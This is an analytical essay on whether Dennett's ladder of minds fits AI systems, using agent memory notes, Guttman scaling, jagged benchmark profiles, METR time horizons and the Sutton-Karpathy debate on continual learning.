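Astra's notes show what an agent could store for later sessions. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record the changes it planned next for two colored mechanisms. In a different setup, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, including one that modeled the guards' patrols and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

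With the levers, the agent might write "left gives nothing, right gives food". In the next session it reads the note and presses right the first time. It behaves like the Gregorian creature that read a label, except that it wrote the label itself after its own trial and error. The agent passes the strict Skinnerian test that the model alone fails, because the results of its actions have lastingly changed what it is disposed to do.

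Like a label, the note can also be wrong or incomplete. If someone rewires the levers between sessions, the agent starts by pressing the wrong one, and it will repeat the mistake in every later session unless it corrects the file. It can benefit only from what it chose to record. If someone deletes the file, the agent has to learn the levers again. If someone copies the file to a second agent, that agent benefits without ever having pressed a lever, whereas a trained rat can't pass on its habit this way.

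Changing the weights would be closer to what happens in an animal. Van Duijn and colleagues list further training as one way to give an agent a memory, alongside long context windows and stored notes. A network's weights can also be changed during use. Competitors on the earlier ARC benchmarks did this with test-time training, in which a program adjusts the weights on the task at hand before the model answers. The technique was a breakthrough in the 2024 competition, where the top score on ARC-AGI-1 reached 53.5%.

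However, those adjustments came from worked examples, so the network was learning from corrections rather than from the consequences of its own actions. A deployed system would be a Skinnerian learner if developers left a policy-gradient program running. In the earlier lever example, one rewarded press on the right was enough for such a program to reverse the preference. If the model served very many people at once, developers would have to keep separate weights for each user or let one user's rewards affect everyone else. Notes avoid this problem because each user's agent can have its own file.

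### Reinforcement or inference?

An agent that reliably switches to the right lever when the left one stops giving rewards has tracked the consequences of its actions. Someone who watched it only at the levers might be unable to tell it from a Skinnerian creature. But the switch could result from reinforcement or from a conclusion the agent drew from a record, and two small experiments would help to tell which.

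In the first, the agent has failed twice on the left and succeeded once on the right. Someone then tells it that a faulty display had swapped the levers' names, so each press was really on the other lever. A system that works from the record can reread it with the names exchanged and change its estimates to 0.67 for the left and 0.25 for the right without another press. The Skinnerian creature has kept only a number for each lever, and its rule can change those numbers only after a press.

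The second experiment keeps the same record but changes the instruction from getting food to avoiding it. An agent that draws conclusions from the record should immediately press the left lever, which has never given food. A creature whose right-lever presses had been reinforced with food would keep pressing right until something else changed its habit.

Current agents would very likely pass both tests, at least with records this short, because they can follow a correction and a new instruction. If so, they get the benefits of trial and error by using words and a model of the situation, which Dennett placed higher up the tower. This reverses the dependence claim for one capacity, because a deployed agent's ability to learn from reward depends largely on its ability to read and reason. The copying that Kwon and colleagues found suggests that weaker models often learn by neither reinforcement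 nor inference, and mostly repeat text from their context.

The agent also differs from Dennett's creature in having no inborn reinforcers to set its standard of success. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover what counts as winning, but the foundation's instructions give it the goal of winning. They begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

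## Is an uneven profile enough to break a ladder?

A deployed model that works out where its options lead, but learns nothing lasting from the results of its actions, seems to skip a level in the middle of Dennett's tower. The tower's nested order rules out skipped levels, so anyone with a list of systems and their capacities can test that order with a method the social scientist Louis Guttman devised for questionnaires.

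### Guttman's test

Suppose you ask people whether they are taller than 150 cm, taller than 160 cm and taller than 170 cm. Anyone who answers yes to the last question should also answer yes to the other two. Questions with this property form a Guttman scale. If the capacities on a ladder are cumulative, they form one too, and you can infer the rest of a system's capacities from its highest one.

Write 1 for a capacity that a system has and 0 for one it lacks, starting with the lowest rung. Four capacities give 16 possible patterns, but only five of them fit a ladder: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. Real data are rarely so tidy, so researchers calculate how closely they fit:

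fit = 1 − (errors / entries)

An entry is a single 1 or 0. One way to count errors is to find the fewest entries you would have to change to make every pattern fit. The usual pass mark is 0.90.

The table below applies this to four capacities in Dennett's order. The scores are invented for illustration, and some are open to dispute.

| System | Inborn behavior | Trial-and-error learning | Inner testing | Cultural tools | Changes needed |
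|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four organisms fit perfectly. The language model needs one change to fit, so there is one error in 20 entries, and the fit is 0.95. If we add four more models with the same pattern, there are five errors in 36 entries, so the fit drops to 0.86 and the ladder fails.

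Moving trial-and-error learning to the top of the ladder removes the models' errors, because they then have the three lower capacities and lack only the highest. The bee and the ape now need one change each, for a fit of 0.94. Someone who sampled these nine systems might conclude that trial-and-error learning is the most advanced capacity. But the best-fitting order depends on the sample. With only one model, Dennett's order would fit better, at 0.95 against 0.90, and with two models the orders would tie. If we added 100 more bee species to the nine systems, Dennett's order would score 0.99 and the other order 0.77.

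Whether an uneven profile breaks a ladder depends on which systems are in the sample, but adding more systems of the same kind provides almost no new evidence about how the capacities are related. Five AI models with the same pattern may be versions of one product, and bee species inherited most of their shared traits from common ancestors.

A fit of 0.86 is also less impressive than it sounds. Guessing the more common value for each capacity, without using the ladder, would get 28 of the 36 entries right, a fit of 0.78. The fit also depends on how errors are counted. Another method predicts a system's pattern from the number of capacities it has, so a model with three should show 1110. The actual pattern, 1011, differs in two places, which lowers the fit to 0.90 with one model and 0.72 with five.

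Some disputes about the scores don't affect whether the ladder holds. Godfrey-Smith isn't sure that any animal except humans tests actions in the strict sense, but an ape that doesn't would score 1100, which still fits the ladder.

Whether the language model's profile has a gap depends on how strictly we judge learning and on whether we score the model or an agent. The model gets a 1 for inborn behavior only on the lenient reading, which lets designers stand in for natural selection. If we apply the strict tests throughout, a model that reasons in writing scores 0011 and needs two changes to fit the ladder. If we apply the lenient tests and count its partial pass on trial and error as a 1, it scores 1111, the same as a human. An AI agent that keeps notes on what its actions led to can earn the 1 for trial and error even on the strict test.

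### Jagged by human standards

Researchers have also measured how uneven AI systems are. The usual word for this unevenness, "jagged", became popular through a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in a journal in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Their experiment included 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The other half worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had guidance on prompting it. The researchers called the frontier of AI's abilities jagged because tasks that seem about equally hard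 to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

The experiment tested people who were using GPT-4, now an old model, and not GPT-4 by itself. The researchers also chose a task they expected GPT-4 to fail, so we can't infer from the result how common such failures were.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models separately on ten broad abilities, with up to ten points for each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

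| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of long-term memory storage use tasks that most people find easy, such as recalling what yesterday's conversation was about or keeping to a format agreed on earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all three parts, which cover linking pieces of information, remembering the gist of something, and remembering it word for word.

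An agent with notes could presumably answer the question about yesterday's conversation. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness. This view is reasonable for finding out what the model itself can do. It is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do at the levers, where a note of which one works may be all it needs.

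An uneven profile does not by itself contradict a ladder. A bee learns from reward but has nothing of human culture, and a ladder predicts that unevenness. An uneven profile breaks the nested order only if the ladder places a weak capacity below a strong one. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't arrange their ten abilities as rungs, so GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage count against a ladder only if it places memory storage below mathematics.

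Two small items within on-the-spot reasoning come closer to Dennett's tower. The adaptation item uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule. They learn only whether each choice was right, and must adjust when the rule changes without warning, as it does when someone rewires the levers. The planning item uses problems such as fitting a trip to three cities around the available flights. GPT-5 got the full point for planning and nothing for adaptation, so it did better on a task resembling a higher floor than on one resembling the floor below.

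A one-point difference is weak evidence, especially when the model is from 2025. Newer models have scored near 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also test learning from results, though some had help from the harness.

Turning points into 1s and 0s also requires choosing a cutoff. If an ability needs five points to count as present, GPT-5 has five of the ten, but if four points are enough, it has eight. The type of average also affects the result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalyzed the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together so that a high score can't make up for one near zero. GPT-5's working memory score is 43.8 out of 100 with an ordinary average of its four parts, but under 2 with the geometric mean.

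### Profiles of newer models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The closest thing to an update was *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which profiled six AI systems by a different method.

Prunty and colleagues compare an ability to a high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two meters is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on where the bar was. Most benchmarks report only a success rate. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 benchmark questions demand, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then used a system's right and wrong answers to estimate how high a demand it could meet.

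The systems differed more across abilities than across model families, which suggests that current models are uneven in broadly similar ways. But the eight dimensions in the final profiles don't include learning from reward, so the profiles can't show whether that rung is missing.

Comparing one ability with another is harder than comparing two systems on the same ability. An athlete who jumps two meters high and six meters long is better at the high jump, even though six is more than two, because far fewer people can match her at it. Prunty and colleagues used a similar idea when they wrote their scales. They intended most adults to meet a demand at level 1 and only a small minority to meet one at level 5. They haven't yet checked this against human performance, and they don't claim that level 4 on one ability equals level 4 on another. Whether a profile is jagged depends on the population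 it is compared with, which for AI systems is nearly always people.

Models may be so uneven by this standard because they face less pressure than animals to be general. Karpathy suggests in *The space of minds* that failing at any task can kill an animal, whereas miscounting the letters in a word does not end a model. This is more plausible for abilities that an animal needs every day, such as noticing that a source of food has run out. It is surely too strong as a claim about every task, since the New Caledonian crows failed 100 trials with the block and came to no harm.

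*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the uneven profile to the training data. It proposes that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behavior, so a network trained on that behavior doesn't acquire them. If this is right, we should expect gaps low on a ladder, because people write down their conclusions far more often than the process that let them learn from a bad meal. The proposal still needs testing, and it would be hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that developers freeze the weights after training.

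### Why the scores still rise together

Despite such jagged profiles, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that the same is true of people taking mental tests. They summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single score that captures as much as possible of the variation among those tested. For example, if two equally weighted tests correlate at 0.8, one combined score captures (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variation in the pair.

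In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in models' scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. They preferred not to call it general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than the tests psychologists give people.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of its strength reflects steady progress, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77% of the variance.

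The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but notes that four models are too few to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that the newer models had nearly reached the top of some of these tests, and a common pattern is hard to detect in scores that hardly vary.

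The research organization Epoch AI found much the same with more benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captured about half the variance, with every benchmark contributing positively. A second, much weaker component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at carrying out long tasks on computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between those from different categories, such as math and coding. It warns that comparing models released years apart raises these correlations.

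Burnell and colleagues (2023), cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three factors rather than one, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests diverse enough to cover human intelligence, and nobody knows yet what a similar set for AI should contain.

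A strong general factor is good evidence that some models are better than others across a wide range of tasks, but those models may still have gaps. A factor describes differences among the systems tested, so it doesn't reflect a capacity they all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 on long-term memory storage, so adding that test to a comparison of the two would not have weakened the general factor.

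The strength of a factor also doesn't show whether the abilities form a ladder. The four organisms in the invented table fit Dennett's order perfectly, yet trial-and-error learning and cultural tools correlate at only 0.33 among them.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the scores go together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, the correlations reflect companies' priorities and are hardly any evidence about which abilities depend on which.

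### Two ladders in opposite directions

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. This is a looser version of Guttman's scale, with expected scores instead of a strict yes or no. But the scale ranks benchmarks by how hard they are for models, and the order might be quite different for people.

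Suppose there are three tests: graduate chemistry, school algebra, and recalling what someone told you yesterday. Results are written in that order, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The weakest of three models passes only chemistry (100), the next passes chemistry and algebra (110), and the strongest passes all three (111). A young child passes only recall (001), a teenager passes algebra and recall (011), and a chemist passes all three (111).

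Each group forms a perfect Guttman scale, but the easiest test for one group is the hardest for the other. Combining all six subjects in one table gives two errors in 18 entries, whether we order the tests by difficulty for the models or for the people. The fit is 0.89, just under the pass mark.

So models can have a clear order among themselves and still look uneven compared with people. The second model is more capable than the first, and the teenager is more capable than the child. But there is no good way to rank the first model against the child, because each passes a test that the other fails.

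### What one exception refutes

Guttman's pass mark allows for some errors because people misread questions and give careless answers. But a single genuine exception disproves the claim that every system with a higher capacity also has the lower ones. Dennett's order scored 0.99 with 100 extra species of bee in the sample, yet the universal claim would still be false if the models' scores were correct.

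A single exception refutes the universal claim, and Winfield and Blackmore's robots with consequence engines are one. Their pattern is 1010 if we again accept design in place of selection. They are a clearer counterexample than a language model, whose pattern depends on how strictly we judge its learning.

A defender of the nested order could limit the claim to evolved animals. The robots and language models would then not be counterexamples, and the evidence that animals which learn from reward also learn associations would be unaffected. But the ladder could then not be used to predict anything about machines.

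The historical order is a claim about how organisms evolved, so even a well-established exception among machines wouldn't refute it. A gap in a living animal's profile would refute it only if the animal's ancestors had never had the missing capacity.

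## Do missing lower capacities limit the higher ones?

Winfield and Blackmore's robots show that the nested order does not hold for machines, but a defender of the ladder can accept this and still argue that a system with a higher capacity but without the lower ones will be brittle or will eventually stop improving. We can test this version of the dependence claim on language models. If it is true, the companies that build these models should have started with the lower capacities.

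### Learning to walk by sight

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), the AI researcher Khurram Javed describes people who completely lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

Their recovery shows that sight can take over from proprioception in walking, even though their first months suggested that walking needed it. But someone who walks by sight will presumably struggle in the dark, where other people can still cross a room. So a higher capacity may need a lower one to develop, to work at all, or only to keep working when conditions change. Javed's own point is that these people recovered because they could still learn, whereas a deployed model's weights cannot.

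### The case for starting at the bottom

The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early form of the problem, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving around. Moravec argued that natural selection had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for hardly any time, so seeing feels easy to us only because we are so good at it.

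Moravec's paradox looks like evidence that higher capacities don't depend on lower ones, since a program can play checkers without being able to see a board. But Moravec thought that human reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", works only because older, unconscious knowledge of perception and movement supports it. He could still be right if checkers is unusual in not needing that support.

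Anthony Zador and colleagues turned this into advice for AI researchers in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as well as the living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. They wanted researchers to concentrate on the abilities humans share with other animals and build up from there.

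Max Bennett's *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023) uses evolutionary order as a guide to what AI lacks. The five breakthroughs he describes are steering towards good things and away from bad ones, learning by reinforcement, simulating actions before taking them, modeling other minds, and language. The order is close to Dennett's. But evolution had to make each change to an animal that was already surviving, and engineers don't have that constraint. So the evolutionary order can suggest capacities that a machine might be missing, but it can't show that the later ones need the earlier ones.

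Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine should learn a model of the world largely by observing it, and then plan with that model. In talks he has added an argument about why language models should fail at long answers. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover. Then

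chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of a mistake at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 1,000 tokens has about 1 chance in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but models that reason in writing often notice a mistake and start again. A model that repairs nine mistakes out of ten has an effective e of 0.1%, which raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%. The argument therefore shows that long work requires a low rate of unrepaired mistakes, but it leaves open whether language models can achieve one.

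### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a more radical case. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no influence on which token comes next.

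Sutton concluded that pretraining can't even provide a head start, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and without a goal no output is better than another. Patel replied that models trained further with reward had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. That seems to undermine his argument, because once developers define what counts as a correct proof, they can check whether pretraining made correct proofs more likely, and it clearly did.

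Sutton's second argument is about learning after training. People become useful in a job by learning how their company works and what its clients want, and nobody could have taught them all of this in advance. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. If they are right, a model with fixed weights might do very well on familiar problems and still be unreliable in a new workplace.

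Sutton expects most of the answer to come from studying what humans share with other animals. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is "just a small veneer on the surface", an image Moravec had used 37 years earlier.

### The case for starting elsewhere

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a reply to the interview, Karpathy (2025) argued that animals don't start from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to learn by trying random movements. Evolution has given its brain a powerful starting point, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

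Karpathy thinks a language model's billions of weights need a rich source of correction. Rerunning evolution is not an option, and human writing is the practical substitute, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning can then refine what pretraining provides. He doubts that AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go without any human games, shows that a system can do without pretraining or a comparable start, because Go is simple and closed compared with the real world.

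The zebra is good evidence that an individual can have a complex skill without first learning it by its own trial and error. Pretraining can likewise give a model useful structure to start from, but Karpathy's comparison leaves out how evolution produced that structure in zebras. Evolution tested the consequences of their behavior, whereas pretraining never tests what happens when a model acts on what it writes.

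Karpathy also expects a different process to produce a different kind of mind. *The space of minds* lists three pressures that shape language models: imitating human text, earning rewards on tasks, and pleasing users. He attributes these to "commercial evolution" more than biological evolution. He calls the resulting minds ghosts, and suggests that they may be to animals as planes are to birds. A plane flies without flapping its wings, so an AI's lack of an animal capacity need not be a weakness. But we can't tell from the analogy which missing capacities are dispensable, like flapping, and which are essential, like wings. Karpathy says he is quite uncertain about the larger question.

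Karpathy and Sutton largely agree about what current systems lack. Willison (2025) quotes a later interview in which Karpathy complained that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He thought developers could and should make their ghosts more animal-like over time. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy also thinks animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't require intelligence. If that is true, learning from reward isn't much of a foundation for thought even in animals.

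The disagreement has since narrowed. In 2025, Sutton said that leaving out goals was starting in the wrong place. In the 2026 interview, Javed said that developers could pretrain as much as they liked, and that the mistake was to stop the learning afterward. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning.

But Javed doubts that developers can switch learning back on in an existing model. Updating all of a network's weights on a single new example tends to damage what it has already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, so that a new example changes only a few weights much, and regularly adding new random units for the network to try out. The network has to learn the step sizes along with everything else, so Javed would train it this way from the beginning. This is also a specific claim about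 dependence, that a system which learns throughout its life has to be built to do so from the start.

### Where the rules are known

These positions imply different weaknesses in language models. If higher capacities can't work at all without lower ones, models should do badly even at advanced mathematics. If higher capacities need lower ones only in new conditions, models should do well where the rules are fixed and worse where they have to find out how things work. Karpathy also expects uneven abilities, so finding them wouldn't show whether he or Sutton is right. It would be more informative to see whether models improve in a weak area without anyone supplying the missing capacity.

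AI's work in mathematics is strong evidence against the first possibility. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 include many computer-checked proofs, and Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for 87 years. Proving theorems is at or near the top of a ladder of this kind, yet the systems that do it have never had to find food or cross a room.

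These results don't refute Sutton, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel that mathematics is more like standard planning, since the consequences of each operation follow from known rules, whereas people have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. In 2026 he said that AI still lacks the ability to learn a model of how something works and then plan with it. The later ARC-AGI-3 results look like a counterexample, because the agents had to find out the rules of each game by playing. Sutton could rightly answer that a grid of colored cells is a very small world, but his claim would then apply to much less than it first appeared to.

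Software is a harder case for Sutton. He said that when more than one solution works, training will find one that generalizes badly as readily as one that generalizes well. Patel answered that a programmer can meet the same specification in many ways, and that coding agents had been getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton replied that researchers keep adjusting the systems until they generalize well. That may explain the improvement, but it gives no reason to expect the improvement to stop.

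### Tasks that take hours

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the length of task that a given AI model completes half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled people an hour, however long the model itself takes.

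In a summary of that work, METR (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, as LeCun's formula would predict. But the horizon has grown. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for o1, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, the rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours means that the failure rate fell by a factor of 1,440.

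That number is very rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Minutes of human work are also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

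The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long tasks take humans in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. None changed the doubling time by 10% or more, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

The kind of task METR used is a bigger limitation for the dependence claim. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. A model with fixed weights should do best under these conditions. The long horizons are therefore good evidence that such a model doesn't have to fail over many steps, but they can't show how it performs when the work changes.

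### Inside the companies

In records of real work, the tasks that agents can complete alone are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded by themselves at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The gap is wider if we require reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for some of OpenAI's tasks being unclear or impossible. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this difference arises because METR timed programmers, and an expert in the right field may be up to ten times as fast. Divided by ten, the benchmark's horizons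 are still three or four times too long.

The big world hypothesis would explain the rest of the gap, because each company has its own tools and habits that a model couldn't have learned in training. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work only partly fits this explanation. Agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running OpenAI's models, which probably depends heavily on the company's own systems. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which one would expect to require responding to unexpected events. Perhaps most of the warning signs in training runs are familiar.

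A new employee would also do badly on the first day. Sutton's argument implies that the employee will pull ahead with experience, so we should look at how results change over a longer effort. METR has some evidence from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. The two best were GPT-5.5, which improved the speed by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which improved it by about 1.5%. Each of the six became more expensive than people at a budget of $3,300 or less.

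METR has seen the same pattern elsewhere, where agents outperform people on small, low-budget tasks but fall behind as budgets grow. People may pull ahead because they learn from their failed ideas. They may also have more original ideas, since the contest's maintainer found many of the models' suggestions unoriginal. We can't tell from the contest which explanation is right.

### Judgment, and the prediction of a stall

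*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially on a set of tasks that now included much longer ones. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

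Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it hard to use where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. So models seem to be weakest where they couldn't learn from consequences during training. This pattern suggests one version of the dependence claim, that models need reward to acquire some higher abilities, though one model can get part of the benefit by imitating another. It doesn't show that they need to keep learning from reward to use those abilities.

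AI progress shows little sign so far of the stall that a missing foundation should cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that these scores come from well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sutton would least expect a stall on such tests. He also gave no date for one, so a year of rapid progress is evidence only against the view that a stall is close.

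### Bodies

Poor performance by robots would show that seeing and moving are hard to build, as Moravec said. Confirming the dependence claim would also require evidence that the higher abilities are weaker when the lower ones are missing.

Knowledge from the top of a ladder can improve performance near the bottom without replacing the capacities that belong there, as an experiment with a robot arm shows. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan and colleagues took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to control the arm. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without that background. The web data helped it work out which object someone meant, but it could still move only in ways it had learned from robot data. The system is old now, so it is little evidence of what robots can do today.

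Self-driving cars raise the question of who does the learning. Sutton's interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that many newer companies train their cars mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers presumably had to compare the simulation with real roads, find the errors and fix them, probably several times. If so, the cars' success depended on learning from the real world, but people did much of that learning.

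### Capacities added late

While this argument has gone on, developers have added much more reward training to language models and given agents notes that carry over between sessions. Some have also begun to change the weights after release. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose developers collect data from many users of its autocomplete model and update the weights in one batch. This largely avoids catastrophic forgetting, but users can't teach their own personal copies of the model.

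If agents keep improving, a defender of dependence can therefore say that the missing capacities have arrived. This is a fair reading of some of the evidence. Astra scored much higher with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows how much memory can matter. But a defender who says this gives up the idea that the higher capacities are built from the lower ones, because in these agents the lower ones came second. In his follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for the civilization that used them.

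The claim also becomes impossible to refute if progress counts as a sign that the lower capacities have arrived and failure counts as a sign that they are still missing. A better test would give two copies of the same agent the same job for several months. One would keep its notes, while the other would start each day with only its original instructions. Halfway through, the employer would change how the work is done without announcing it. If Sutton is right about the big world, the copy without notes should fall further behind as the weeks pass and keep making the same mistakes after the change. If both copies do equally well, the copy without notes lacked nothing it needed for that job.

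## Should profiles on several dimensions replace the ladder?

An agency profile gives a system's level on each of several dimensions without combining them into a single position. A language model that plans well but learns nothing lasting from its actions is high on one dimension and low on another. It hasn't skipped a rung, because the dimensions aren't ranked.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such profiles in the past few years. They avoid the ladder's worst problem with machines. But a ladder lets people predict one capacity from another, and it isn't obvious that a list of levels on separate dimensions can do this.

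### Profiles of animal minds

Birch, Schnell and Clayton had already tried the method on animals in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), where they argued against ranking species as more or less conscious. They wrote that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". Doctors had long placed patients with disorders of consciousness on a scale from coma to wakefulness, and critics objected that one scale leaves out important differences between patients. Birch and colleagues expected species to differ in even more ways.

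They proposed five dimensions instead:

- Perceptual richness is how finely an animal consciously perceives things, and it needs a separate level for each sense. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision.
- Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's experiences of good and bad vary. Rats will enter a cold chamber to drink sugar water, and they put up with more cold for a sweeter drink, so they seem to weigh the two against each other.
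- Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of most mammals' brains, so they may be less unified than mammals.
- Temporality is how far experience hangs together over time. It runs from a continuous flow of moments to remembering the past and planning for the future, as some jays seem to do when they store food.
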